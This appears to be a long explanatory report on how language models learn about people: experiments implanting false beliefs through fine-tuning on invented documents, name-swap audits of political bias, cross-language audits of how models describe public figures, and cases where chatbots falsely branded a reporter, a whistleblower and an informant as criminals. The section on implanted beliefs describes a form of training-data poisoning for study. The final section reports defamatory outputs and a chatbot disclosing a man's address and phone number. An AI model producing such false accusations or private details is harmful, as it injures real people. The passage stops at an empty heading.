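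Two other findings suggest that the ten reports are at a disadvantage. Ai2's *Studying how models learn* tracks facts through the training of the open model Olmo. The model's confidence in a fact jumped after each exposure and then faded until the fact appeared again, but it faded more slowly when the repeats were paraphrases. Ninety stories rewritten by different newsrooms provide many paraphrases. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) observes that models trained on contradictory answers tend to prefer the correct one. It explains that scattered errors are hard to predict, which implies that models would lose this preference if the errors were consistent. Stories that all repeat the prosecution's account are consistent with one another. However, that study uses problems with correct answers, and a model can't work out the verdict for itself from a story about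 Tarrask.

The form of the question should matter as well. Only ten of the stories cover the verdict, and all ten say that the jury acquitted Tarrask. A model that follows its training text could answer "What was the verdict?" correctly and still describe Tarrask as the manager accused of arson when a user asks who he is. Mayne and colleagues saw hints of this pattern in informal tests on retracted scientific papers. In some cases a model gave a paper's conclusions when asked about the subject, but correctly said that the journal had retracted the paper when asked about the paper itself. They left these tests out of their study because copies of a paper from before its retraction, and articles discussing it, could also explain the answers.

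### From fine-tuning to real news

Fine-tuning shows a model many documents about one claim in a short time, whereas in pretraining, stories about a person are spread among trillions of tokens on other subjects. In an online discussion of the paper, several readers doubted that the effect would also occur in pretraining.

One objection was that models know Harry Potter is fictional, whereas they should think Hogwarts exists if pretraining ignored labels. The researchers replied that many documents plainly discuss Harry Potter as a series of books and films, which is closer to a denial within the sentence than to a warning label. One of the team had also trained Kimi K2.5 on a false account of an earthquake destroying San Francisco in 2023. The model often brought up the earthquake while reasoning and then dismissed it as the plot of a film, such as *San Andreas*. A model seems able to classify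 a story as fiction when the story fits a fictional work it knows, but ordinary criminal accusations seldom fit one.

Another reader argued that pretraining contains its own corrections. A model that named Sheeran as the winner would predict the accurate reports about Lyles badly, so training would push it to confine the false story to its original context. Fine-tuning on one claim removes most of that pressure. The objection is strong for an Olympic final, which thousands of articles describe correctly, but much weaker for Tarrask, because the training text contains hardly any other account of who started the fire.

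Others suspected the training settings. The researchers had trained a small set of added weights, known as a LoRA adapter, and left the original weights unchanged. Their results were stable across adapters of different sizes, but they agreed that it would be worth training all the weights, and training more slowly, as in pretraining.

Few web pages also contain a warning every other sentence that the text is false, so a model may never have learned what such warnings mean. In that case, more examples could teach it. Mayne and colleagues tried this on a small scale, with mixed or negative results. Newspaper corrections are more common, so a model may have learned more about them.

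A small follow-up shows how hard this is to test. In *gabeorosan's shortform*, the forum user gabeorosan reported that a flat denial did little, but that naming a known fiction author as the source, or having a credible expert reject the claim, reduced belief significantly. Another user pointed out that a test on a single claim can't show whether a model has learned to heed denials or only to reject that claim. gabeorosan agreed that the result was largely due to phrasing, and found that any mention of athletics or medals in the denial seemed to make a significant difference.

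Fine-tuning on a narrow subject also changes a model in ways that ordinary pretraining might not. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that such training leaves visible traces in a model's internal activity. Slocum and colleagues found these traces even when the model was processing unrelated web pages, and their models sometimes mentioned the implanted fact where it was barely relevant. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary web text reduced the problem without weakening belief much. This is modest evidence that the belief doesn't depend on training only on false documents, though half of the training text is still far more than the share of the web about any one person.

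Sutradhar and Roger found that, as a side effect, models trained on documents about one false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones, including well-known fictional places like Hogwarts. Models may therefore believe in Sheeran's fictitious medal partly because they have become worse at telling real from invented in general. That can't be the whole explanation, because in the same study a model trained on one false fact still showed internal signs of treating other false facts as false.

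The number of documents is another problem. In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, models typically came to believe a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and Tarrask has 100. For plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well, and popular news stories do reappear on many sites, but coverage of a local trial would probably fall far short of that range.

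Ivanov noted in mid-2026 that *Negation Neglect* was the only published paper on the effect. Its researchers have suggested spreading documents marked as false, covering many claims, through pretraining, along with documents that coherently explain why the claims are false. They also proposed searching Olmo's public training data for a natural case. A good candidate would be a person about whom little exists except old news stories with correction notes.

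## Swapping 984 politicians' names in the same sentences

In the training experiments, researchers chose the text about a person that a model was trained on. Finished models have already been trained on a great deal of text about real politicians, and a name-swap test can reveal some of the effect without access to that text. In the largest such test, a 2026 audit, Elbouanani and colleagues had 16 language models judge thousands of sentences about a politician. They put each of 984 real names into every sentence and recorded how the judgement changed.

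The tasks resemble real uses of such models, for instance sorting news items by how serious an ethical concern they describe. If the name affects the result, the model may put two politicians who did the same thing in different categories.

### Names, sentences and labels

The names came from CC-News, a collection of 44 million English-language news articles from September 2016 to March 2018. Software found the people in the articles and matched them to Wikidata, the open database that supports Wikipedia. The researchers picked politicians whom the articles mentioned often, sorted them by party into seven positions from far left to far right, and balanced the list across positions and countries. Men on the list outnumber women about four to one.

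GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, wrote the sentences. For each one, the researchers gave it a target label and five keywords. They told it to write in a journalistic style, avoid real places and events, use X in place of the politician's name, and imply the label without stating it. One sentence describes X listening to residents at a town hall and proposing solutions, which is a sign of good leadership whoever X is.

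| Task | Labels and their weights | Sentences | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Excellent 4, good 3, bad 2, catastrophic 1 | 1,000 | 0.471 |
| Policy intent | Public good 3, populism 2, lobbying 1 | 1,050 | 0.837 |
| Misconduct | Minor lapse 3, conflict of interest 2, requires investigation 1 | 1,050 | 0.552 |
| Sentiment | Positive 3, neutral 2, negative 1 | 1,050 | 0.766 |

Each model judged every sentence with every name in English, Russian and Chinese, under four versions of the instructions. That makes about 784 million judgements of politicians. The researchers ran similar tests on countries and companies. The models were versions of Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Aya with downloadable weights, released between December 2023 and April 2025. They are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. The researchers left out GPT and Gemini because so many queries would have cost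 too much.

The F1 column shows how well the models' answers matched the intended labels, where 1 is perfect. The low scores for misconduct and leadership suggest that the wording makes the label less clear than intended. Undisclosed ties to a company are a conflict of interest, but many readers would say they also require investigation. When two labels seem to fit, a name can more easily influence which one the model chooses.

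Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) warn in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs* that fixed sentences with a slot for a name can also distort measurements of bias. Elbouanani and colleagues checked for this by using seven of the models to score the same politicians on sentences from European newspapers. The scores from real and machine-written sentences correlated at between 0.70 and 0.98, depending on the model and language, so the ranking of politicians doesn't depend much on GPT-5.1's prose.

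### The score, worked by hand

For one sentence and one name, the model gives each label a probability. The raw score s is the average of the label weights w, with each weight counted in proportion to its probability P:

s = Σ w(label) × P(label)

Suppose a model reads a misconduct sentence about Lena Marbrook, the invented councillor. It gives "minor lapse" a probability of 0.2, "conflict of interest" 0.5 and "requires investigation" 0.3. Her raw score is 3 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.3 = 1.9.

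Some sentences describe worse conduct than others, so 1.9 means little by itself. The researchers compare it with the scores that the other names received in the same sentence:

δ = (s − μ) / σ

Here μ is the mean of the raw scores across all the names, and σ is their standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores vary.

A smaller version with two labels and three names is easy to work through. Let "minor lapse" have a weight of 1 and "requires investigation" a weight of 0, so that the raw score is just the probability of the lenient label. The model gives Marbrook 0.2 and two of her colleagues 0.5 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5, and the standard deviation is

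σ = √[((−0.3)² + 0² + 0.3²) / 3] = √0.06 ≈ 0.245

Marbrook's standardised score is −0.3 / 0.245, or about −1.22. Her colleagues score 0 and about 1.22.

The researchers average δ over all the sentences in a task, then average across the four tasks to get one number for each politician. A positive number means the models gave that name more favorable labels than they gave the average politician on the list.

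This method cannot detect any treatment that all politicians share. If a model leaned towards "requires investigation" for everyone in politics, the average would still be zero. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026) found such a shared effect when language models playing voters read the same posts anonymously and under the names of the leaders of Spain's three main parties. For posts about corruption, every name lowered support compared with the anonymous version, by between 0.17 and 0.40 depending on the leader and the set of voters. Comparing the leaders only with one another would have missed most of that drop.

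Dividing by σ also removes the size of the differences. If the three raw scores had been 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51, a difference too small to notice in practice, the standardised scores would still be −1.22, 0 and 1.22. A politician's final number therefore measures how regularly the models rank that name above or below the others, not how often the name would change a label.

### The highest and lowest scores

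These are the most extreme averages over all models, languages and tasks. They describe the models' output and are not findings about anyone's conduct.

| Politician | Known as | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Jacinda Ardern | Former prime minister of New Zealand | +0.55 |
| Alexei Navalny | Late Russian opposition leader | +0.50 |
| Joe Biden | Former US president | +0.37 |
| Caroline Lucas | Former Green member of the UK parliament | +0.32 |
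| Jeremy Corbyn | Former leader of the UK Labour Party | +0.31 |
| Viktor Yanukovych | Former president of Ukraine | −0.45 |
| Vladimir Zhirinovsky | Late Russian nationalist leader | −0.45 |
| Marine Le Pen | French far-right politician | −0.52 |
| Silvio Berlusconi | Late former prime minister of Italy | −0.63 |
| Donald Trump | US president | −0.87 |

Politicians of the centre, centre-left and left averaged 0.040, and those of the right and far right averaged −0.052. Women averaged 0.075 and men −0.019. Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread within the groups, was 0.961 for politics and 0.989 for gender. Statisticians usually call anything above 0.8 large.

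The gaps are large relative to the spread of scores because most politicians' scores lie close together. The political gap of 0.092 is 0.961 times the spread, which is therefore just under 0.1. Trump's score is about nine times that far from zero. The audit found a slight tilt across hundreds of politicians and a much stronger effect for a few famous names.

The gender and left-right gaps overlap a little, because women make up 23% of the centre-to-left group and 13% of the right-wing one. If being a woman raised a politician's score by 0.094 in every party, that imbalance would account for only about 0.010 of the 0.092 gap between left and right.

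The scores also depend on the task. Far-right politicians scored −0.131 on policy intent, against 0.017 for everyone else, because the models more often labelled the same policy "populism" or "lobbying" when it came from them. On leadership they scored slightly higher than the others, at 0.017 against −0.003. The models seem to have picked up something more specific than hostility to the far right, such as a picture of its politicians as forceful and populist, since hostility alone would not produce favourable leadership scores. All ten of the top scorers on leadership were women.

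The names seem to have only a small effect on how often the models choose a wrong label. The models' average F1 was 0.03 lower for Navalny than for the typical politician. Trump's name was in the lowest quarter for F1 in more than 45% of the combinations of model, language, task and instructions, but so were Ardern's and Hillary Clinton's. The models were no more accurate about the politicians they favoured. Replacing the names with X did not significantly change accuracy, so names must cause few errors compared with those the models make anyway.

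### Larger models and instruction tuning

The average size of the scores, ignoring their sign, was 0.105 for larger models and 0.076 for smaller ones, a small difference (effect size 0.293). These averages cover countries and companies as well as politicians.

Within each model, standardisation gives every sentence's scores the same spread, whether the names changed the probabilities a lot or hardly at all. A model's average can rise only if the same names score consistently high or low across sentences. The figures therefore show that larger models rank politicians more consistently, which could happen without any single name having more influence on an answer.

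A 2025 study of 1,319 politicians by Elbouanani and colleagues provides separate evidence that the influence also grows with model size. It compared average sentiment without dividing by the spread. Llama 3 with 70 billion weights and Qwen with 72 billion rated right-wing and far-right politicians more negatively than the small versions of the same models did, and left-wing and centre-left politicians more positively. When the sentences were in Arabic, the large Llama showed a significant penalty for the far right, but the small one did not.

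*Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) suggests why a model's size might matter. The study tested Pythia, a family of open models, by placing statements such as "The capital of Slovenia is Oz" before a question and measuring how much the answer shifted. For 73 of 122 kinds of question, the 6.9-billion-weight model's answers about real people, places and other subjects shifted significantly less than its answers about invented ones. The difference tended to grow with model size, and the smallest model, with 70 million weights, showed no difference. Larger models seem to retain more about a name, so the text they are given has less effect on the answer.

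Instruction tuning, by contrast, reduces the deviation from neutral. The audit tested four models in both a base version, straight from pretraining, and an instruction-tuned version. The base versions of Qwen3 with 8 and 14 billion weights deviated further from neutral than the tuned ones, while both versions of the smallest Llama stayed close to neutral. In every case, left-wing names still scored higher than right-wing ones.

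It is unclear how much tuning reduces the bias, and the paper's two figures for this are not safe to quote because it uses them for two different quantities. It gives 0.346 for instructed models and 0.432 for base models as the variation in scores between languages, then gives the same numbers as the overall size of the bias. The second use looks like the mistake, because the average size of the bias elsewhere in the paper is between about 0.08 and 0.22, and the effect size printed with these numbers, 0.086, is exactly the difference between them.

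Elbouanani and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that instruction tuning restrains biases learned in pretraining. They also point out that the people who rate answers, and the guidelines they follow, can introduce new biases. Comparing four pairs of models can reveal only the net effect of instruction tuning.

Language made a larger difference than size. The average bias was 0.203 in English, 0.088 in Russian and 0.085 in Chinese, again in the same direction. The researchers attribute the difference to training text that is mostly English. Aya, which was trained in other languages partly on text translated from English, showed biases about as strong in those languages as in English.

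### What a politician's score might reflect

The audit acknowledges that its scores may reflect "world-knowledge-like priors rather than normative unfairness". A model might lean towards "requires investigation" for a politician because investigators have found wrongdoing, and a human editor might do the same.

The scores for Berlusconi and Navalny show how hard it is to separate a politician's record from news coverage of it. Italy's highest court upheld Berlusconi's conviction for tax fraud in 2013. Russian courts convicted Navalny of embezzlement and fraud, in cases that the European Court of Human Rights found arbitrary. Both men have fraud convictions, but Berlusconi scores −0.63 and Navalny +0.50. English-language news mostly presented Navalny's convictions as persecution, and the models may have learned that framing. But the European court largely agreed with it, so the models may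 equally have learned an accurate account.

Neither the main text nor the appendices compare the scores with the tone or amount of each politician's coverage. The researchers already had a rough measure of amount, because they had counted mentions in CC-News to choose the politicians. They come closest to such a comparison when discussing companies. They suggest that TEPCO, which ran the Fukushima nuclear plant, scored low because of widely reported controversies, but they did not test this. They also found that publicly listed companies scored higher on quality but worse on violations than private or state-owned ones. They attribute this to prominent companies attracting both praise and scrutiny, which could also be true of prominent politicians.

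Some of the scores probably have little to do with news coverage. The appendices list the pairs of politicians whom the models treated most alike, and most of these pairs have the same or similar first names, such as Brian Stanley and Brian Burston, or Jacek Ozdoba and Jacek Zalek. When a model has learned little about a politician, the name itself seems to determine much of the output. This resembles what Shwartz and colleagues found with GPT-2, except that here the first name isn't associated with a famous person.

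The evidence that the models respond to the individual is stronger for well-known politicians. In the 2025 study, Elbouanani and colleagues had GPT-4 invent a counterpart of the same gender, birth year and country for each politician. Most of the gap between left and right disappeared when they used these invented names. Women's names still scored slightly higher than men's, and Russian and other non-Western names slightly lower. Part of the gender gap in the later audit may therefore come from female names in general rather than from press coverage of Ardern or Lucas.

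The Pythia study did test the amount of text. It counted how often a name and the correct answer appeared within 50 words of each other in the training data, then compared that count with how easily a misleading statement changed the model's answer. Answers tended to be somewhat harder to change when there was more text, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in the rankings. Answers about rarely mentioned subjects could be easy or hard to change, while answers about the most mentioned subjects were seldom easy to change. The study did not measure whether the text was favourable.

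### What a test of framing would need

Testing the effect of framing requires comparing a model's scores with the text it learned from. This isn't possible for the audit's 16 models, because their developers released the weights without the full training text. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) made the comparison for the open OLMo models, but on policy issues instead of people. The stances in the training documents correlated with the stances in the models' answers at 0.88 on average. For the newest version, the correlation was 0.91 after pretraining and 0.96 after fine-tuning on example answers, which suggests that most of the correlation arose during pretraining.

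Applying the same approach to politicians would mean measuring the tone of the documents about each one. *From Entity Mentions to Tone* (2026) describes a way to have a language model rate how favourably each news source treats each person. The paper notes that such models may have their own biases about politicians. If a model tends to give Trump low scores, it may rate neutral coverage of him as negative, and the coverage scores would then agree with the audit scores because of the model's bias. Hiding the names before rating would reduce this problem, though a phrase like "the 45th president" would still identify Trump.

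Researchers would also need a measure of each politician's record that doesn't come from the press, such as court judgments and official sanctions. They could then estimate

score = a + b × tone + c × log(mentions) + d × record

where b is the difference that tone makes among politicians with similar records and similar amounts of coverage. With 984 politicians, a correlation as weak as 0.1 would show up as statistically significant nearly nine times in ten. The record would be the weak point. Courts differ in their independence, as Navalny's case shows, and much conduct that voters reasonably care about never reaches a court. Whatever the record leaves out would end up in b and look like framing.

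An experiment with invented politicians would avoid that. Researchers could write one list of acts each for Marbrook and several other fictional councillors, then produce two sets of articles, one that dwells on an accusation and one that mentions it briefly among other news. They would train copies of one model on each set and insert the councillors' names into the audit's sentences. They should also run each sentence with X in place of the name, as an anonymous baseline, and report the raw scores alongside the standardised ones. They would need several copies for each set, because two training runs on the same text can produce different models.

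## Nineteen models describe 3,991 political figures

In a name-swap audit, the model only labels sentences it is given, but chatbot users more often ask who someone is and read the answer. For *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 politically relevant people in up to six languages, then measured how favourable each description was. They first posted the work in October 2024, but the journal version uses answers collected in November and December 2024 from models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V2.5, which are several generations behind those of late 2026.

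### One description, one rating

The researchers illustrate their method with Edward Snowden, the former contractor who in 2013 leaked documents about surveillance by the US National Security Agency. They prompted Claude with "Tell me about Edward Snowden" without hinting that they would rate the answer. Claude wrote a short profile that covered his job, the leaks, his flight to Hong Kong and then Russia, and the US espionage charges, on which he has never stood trial. It added that some people see him as a hero and others as a traitor.

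The researchers then pasted the profile into a new conversation with the same model, said "someone" had written it, and asked what its writer probably thought of Snowden. Claude had to choose one of five labels, from "very negative" to "very positive", and chose "neutral". The labels count as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so Claude's English score for Snowden is 0.5.

Buyl and colleagues explain in their 2024 preprint why they needed two steps. In trials where models assessed 200 people, the models often gave no label unless they had first written a description. Asking for a moral evaluation led to refusals, which were less common when the text seemed to come from a stranger.

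Each model answered once per person in each language it officially supports. The 77 combinations of model and language produced 307,307 answers. The researchers discarded 14.26% of them because the description was a refusal or did not match the person's Wikipedia summary. For example, Baichuan, a Chinese model, described Dmitry Pavlov as the physiologist known for his work with dogs. After two further filters, 257,417 answers about 3,978 people remained.

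This cleaning also removed some politically interesting behaviour. When the researchers asked YandexGPT about Hunter Biden in Russian, it replied only that many websites had information on the topic. GigaChat, from the Russian bank Sberbank, changed the subject when asked to rate a text about Alexei Navalny. The scores therefore don't reflect cases where a model treats a dissident differently from others by declining to discuss them.

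### How people got on the list

The names come from Pantheon, a database of 88,937 notable people drawn from Wikipedia. The researchers kept people born after 1850 who were still alive in 1920 or later and had a Wikipedia summary in all six official UN languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. They then scored each person's popularity as

ln(L) + ln(v) − ln(CV)

where L is the number of Wikipedia editions with a page on the person, v is the number of page views outside the English edition, and CV measures how unevenly those views were spread over time. Politicians and military figures needed a score of 13. Journalists, judges and businesspeople needed 15, and most other occupations 16. A politician with pages in 40 languages and a CV of 1 would need about 11,000 views, and a footballer about 222,000. Activists, diplomats and political scientists faced no threshold.

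Subtracting ln(CV) lowers the score of anyone whose readers arrived in one burst, such as during the week of a scandal. Together with the six-language rule, this probably excludes most people known for a single news story. The sample overrepresents Westerners, especially Americans, and underrepresents Africans.

To compare models on thousands of people, the researchers had GPT-4 read each person's English Wikipedia summary and assign tags from a list of 61. They adapted the list from the Manifesto Project, which codes what political parties say in their manifestos. Snowden's tags include freedom and human rights, democracy, a negative view of the United States and a positive view of Russia. The last probably reflects his Russian citizenship, which is weak evidence of his opinions. Buyl and colleagues did not check the tags systematically, and they acknowledge that relying on English summaries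 may give a Western slant to tags such as "involved in corruption". A wrong tag can't favour one model, because the same tags are used for all of them, but it can mislead readers about what the models disagree on.

### Differences by language and by developer

The scores clearly varied with the language of the question. In Chinese, models gave relatively high scores to people tagged as favourable to China and low scores to its critics. In Russian, they were more favourable to critics of the West. Scores in English, French and Spanish were strongly correlated, and in these languages the models favoured people associated with human rights, equality, multiculturalism and environmentalism.

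Scores also varied with the developer's region. Models from Arab countries differed most from the rest, giving lower scores to people associated with human rights, peace and minority groups. Western models favoured those people. Chinese models were particularly critical of people tagged as opponents of China.

The contrast was starkest between US companies' models in English and Chinese companies' models in Chinese. The researchers listed the 20 people with the widest gaps in each direction. Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists dominated the list of people whom the US models portrayed more favourably. Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders dominated the other list, with some exceptions. Each gap rests on at most six US scores and four Chinese ones, so some wide gaps among nearly 4,000 people will arise by chance, but chance would not explain the concentration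 of Hong Kong opposition politicians on one list.

Models from different companies in the same country also differed. Among US models, Google's Gemini was the most favourable to people associated with progressive values, and xAI's Grok was relatively favourable to those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models resembled Grok, and Meta's resembled Gemini. In China, Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable to people linked with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, while Baidu's model favoured those linked with central planning.

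### When a model grades its own text

The score depends on both how a model describes someone and how it rates its own description. If two models wrote the same paragraph about Edward Snowden, but one rated it neutral and the other positive, their scores would differ. The grading question also includes the person's name, so a model could answer mostly from its associations with Snowden rather than from the text.

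Teuken, a small German-built model, often answered "very negative", but it is unclear from the scores alone whether it wrote harsher descriptions or graded more harshly. Average scores also varied by language, with the highest in Arabic and Chinese and the lowest in Russian. The researchers did not subtract each language's average because they decided that this would create false disagreements. For example, every model gave the top label to Nicholas Winton, who helped rescue Jewish children from Czechoslovakia before the Second World War. Lowering his score in Chinese would make it look as if the models disagreed about him.

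Other studies suggest that the grader affects the level of such scores more than the pattern. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had models from three developers grade the same pairs of texts for even-handedness. The graders called between 85.9% and 97.2% of the pairs even-handed, but they agreed on which topics scored worst and in which direction the texts leaned. Waight and colleagues used nine human graders, who did not know which language each question had been asked in. In 75.3% of comparisons, they found answers about China's leaders and institutions more favourable when the question was in Chinese than when it was in English. Self-grading is therefore unlikely to have produced the whole contrast over China, though it may have exaggerated or reduced it. Having every model grade every description would separate differences in grading from differences in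 the descriptions.

### Causes that the design cannot separate

Several explanations fit the results. The press in each language covers the same people differently, so a question in Chinese may draw on associations formed from Chinese news. Developers also choose which texts to train on and shape answers in post-training. Governments may require developers to shape some answers. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes Chinese rules that oblige companies to restrict politically sensitive content. The researchers also wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and Modern Standard Arabic, the forms that officials and national media use, which may have led the models to answer in a more official tone.

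The comparison of US models in English with Chinese models in Chinese changes the developer and the language at once. Invented scores for one activist show what this hides:

| | Question in English | Question in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| US models | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Chinese models | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The headline gap is 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50. Changing only the language makes a difference of 0.10 for the US models and 0.20 for the Chinese ones. Changing only the developer makes a difference of 0.30 in English and 0.40 in Chinese. Four of the US models and all four Chinese ones support both languages, so researchers could use the published data to make a table like this for real people.

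Even then, the developer's share would mix the effects of post-training with those of the training text, including its balance of languages. YandexGPT supports only Russian and English, for example, so Russian text probably makes up a much larger share of its training data than of Claude's. Buyl and colleagues conclude that design choices matter in addition to the text available in each language, but they say they did not try to identify the causes, because most developers disclose too little.

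Waight and colleagues provide better evidence about one cause. When they trained a Llama 2 model on state-scripted news, it became more favourable to the Chinese government in other languages as well as in Chinese. In a separate test, they gave commercial models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of Chinese state media. The models correctly completed 3% to almost 10% of these phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web, so their training data probably included state media.

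They also studied 37 countries besides China, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of a language. Models wrote more favourably about governments with little press freedom in the local language than in English, but there was little difference for countries with a free press. This is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from those with a free press in many other ways. But US companies built the models, so the developer's nationality can't explain the difference.

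### What audits of newer models found

Further research has supported the effect of language more than the effect of the developer's country. Amayuelas and colleagues tested 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics, such as immigration and climate change. For each combination, the model wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten meant to be neutral. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the passages for and against, then used it to measure where the neutral passages fell between the two sides. Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation, topic for 26% and the choice of model for 12%.

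However, no language leaned the same way on every topic, and the pattern matched established measures of cultural values no better than chance. The result may also depend on how the researchers translated their prompts.

Only 12% of the variation was systematic. The other 88% came from differences among prompts within the same combination of model, language and topic. Those prompts asked for different genres and aspects of a topic, so they varied more than requests like "Tell me about Edward Snowden." Still, the finding is a reason to distrust any single score in the Snowden study, which used one wording and collected one answer per person from each model in each language, though averages over hundreds of people are more reliable.

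*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports differences between languages large enough to change comparisons between models, but it cites another 2026 study that found very few significant differences.

The results on developers are more mixed. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) placed 66 models among Swiss parliamentarians using answers to a voting-advice questionnaire. All fell in a narrow centre-left area, and the developer's region made no detectable difference. Chinese and American developers may have little reason to differ on Swiss policy.

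*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models were critical of the Chinese government in disputes involving China, while DeepSeek sided with it in four cases and the French model Mistral in two. Mistral also reversed its stance in 11 cases when the question was reworded.

How US companies' models compare with one another has also changed. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used role-playing to score eight models from −100 (conservative) to +100 (liberal). Seven, including Claude, scored between 19 and 39, while Grok averaged −7.8, which was not significantly different from zero. In 2024, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had resembled Grok in how they portrayed people.

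Two studies from July 2026 show how much the answer depends on whether a name appears. *Geopolitical alignment* (2026) had models score identical policies and changed only which government endorsed them.

| Model | US endorsement | EU endorsement | Chinese endorsement | Russian endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.5 | 78.6 | 66.6 | 63.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 72.0 | 72.0 | 54.5 | 56.9 |
| Gemini | 85.0 | 83.0 | 49.9 | 36.2 |

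DeepSeek was the one clear exception. The same four families of models also voted on the texts of 5,555 UN resolutions. Yet *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models from United Nations* (2026) found that all four were farthest from the United States, and that the three American ones were closest to Russia among the Security Council's permanent members. Many of the resolutions endorse broad humanitarian or development principles that the United States rejects as part of larger diplomatic packages. So models that rate a policy lower because Russia endorses it may still agree with many of Russia's votes.

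In *Beyond Western Politics*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested what models associate with named leaders in the United States and India. They gave six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus, two sentences that differed only in the name and asked which was more plausible. The models' associations were positive 93.0% of the time for Biden, Obama and Kennedy, and 6.2% for Trump, Nixon and Bush. Among the Indian leaders, associations were balanced for Narendra Modi, mostly positive for former prime minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee and mostly negative for two leaders named Gandhi.

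The percentages probably overstate the tilt in ordinary answers, because the sentences contained no evidence for either choice and a slight preference could decide the outcome every time. Politicians' records may also explain part of the gap, since Nixon resigned over Watergate. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, an AI security company.

Parliamentary votes allow a test closer to real decisions. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, Burakowski and colleagues, 2026) had models vote on 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish motions. The models voted most like left-wing and centre-left parties. The researchers then repeated each motion with a party's name attached and measured the change in support. If a model backs 60 of 100 motions with no party named and 45 when the same motions are attributed to a party, that party's score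 is −15.

Comparison with an anonymous baseline can detect a penalty shared by everyone, which standardised name-swap scores miss. Mistral's 7-billion-weight model supported motions less when they carried the name of almost any Norwegian party, and a DeepSeek model of the same size did so for almost every Spanish party. Across most models, the most consistent penalties fell on conservative and far-right parties, including Spain's Vox and the Dutch PVV. The study tested parties instead of individuals and used mostly older models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

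It also included two models built for a national language. The Norwegian one, NorskGPT, supported motions more when they were attributed to the Socialist Left and less when they were attributed to the far-left Red Party or the Conservatives. Specialising in Norwegian had not given it a general preference for Norway's parties.

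## Reporters, whistleblowers and informants mistaken for criminals

A model can get a person's part in an event wrong and name them as the culprit in a crime that someone else committed or that never happened. This error, called misattribution, has affected people including a court reporter, a whistleblower and an FBI informant, whose names appeared in news coverage of other people's crimes.

| Person | Part in the events | What the system wrote |
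|---|---|---|
| Martin Bernklau, Germany | Reported on criminal trials | Copilot falsely described him as a convicted child abuser |
| Brian Hood, Australia | Exposed a bribery scandal | ChatGPT falsely stated that he went to prison for it |
| James Keene, United States | Helped the FBI investigate a suspected serial killer | He alleges that Google's AI Overviews falsely described him as a murderer serving life |

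### The coverage and the answers

Bernklau had reported from the courts in Tübingen for decades. In 2024 he typed his name and location into Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, to see how it would treat the articles on his culture blog. The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered* (2024), which draws on the German broadcaster SWR, reports that besides the false abuse conviction, Copilot falsely wrote that he had been involved in an escape from a psychiatric hospital and had exploited grieving women as an undertaker. Copilot also called it "unfortunate" that a man with this supposed record had a family, and it supplied his address, phone number and a route planner.

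Copilot can search the web and link to what it finds, but only one of the four YouTube videos it linked to was Bernklau's own. The other three were of the opening of a Hitler museum, the Nuremberg trials and a footballer singing the German national anthem. The accusations may therefore have come from the model's weights, or from pages that Copilot retrieved but did not cite.

Retrieval later changed Copilot's answer about Bernklau. After SWR's report, The Decoder's writer asked Copilot who he was, and it answered that an AI system had falsely labelled him a child molester. Microsoft's attempt to remove the false statements had worked for only a few days.

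Hood was the mayor of Hepburn Shire in Victoria, Australia, when he complained about ChatGPT in 2023. 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a Taiwanese guide to such disputes, reports that his lawyers gave OpenAI 28 days to correct the answer, citing Reuters and the Canberra Times. ChatGPT normally answered without searching the web at that time, so the error almost certainly came from its weights. OpenAI changed how a newer version described him, and the older version returned an error message when users asked about him, which hid the association without removing it.

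Keene was serving a ten-year sentence for drug offences when the FBI offered him early release if he befriended another prisoner, Larry Hall, and got him to talk. Hall had been convicted of kidnapping, and investigators suspected him of several murders. The Apple TV series *Black Bird* dramatised the story. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), Keene's lawsuit alleges that from May 2025 AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of Google's search results, falsely stated that he was serving life without parole "according to Wikipedia". He says the Wikipedia article contained no such statement.

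Google's system writes these summaries using pages that its search engine finds. If Keene's account is right, the error probably arose when the model combined or misread those pages. Keene alleges that in June 2026 an Overview falsely placed him in Butner, North Carolina, where Hall is in prison serving life without parole. That looks like a fact about Hall applied to Keene. But Keene also alleges that an Overview falsely said he was serving life for the murders of three women, which doesn't fit Hall either, since Hall was convicted of kidnapping.

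Keene also objects to smaller errors. He alleges that other Overviews falsely called him a "drug/gun dealer" and a "drug-dealing kingpin", and that one falsely added a weapons charge to his sentence. These Overviews identified the right man and roughly the right offence, but allegedly exaggerated how serious it was.

### A name beside a crime

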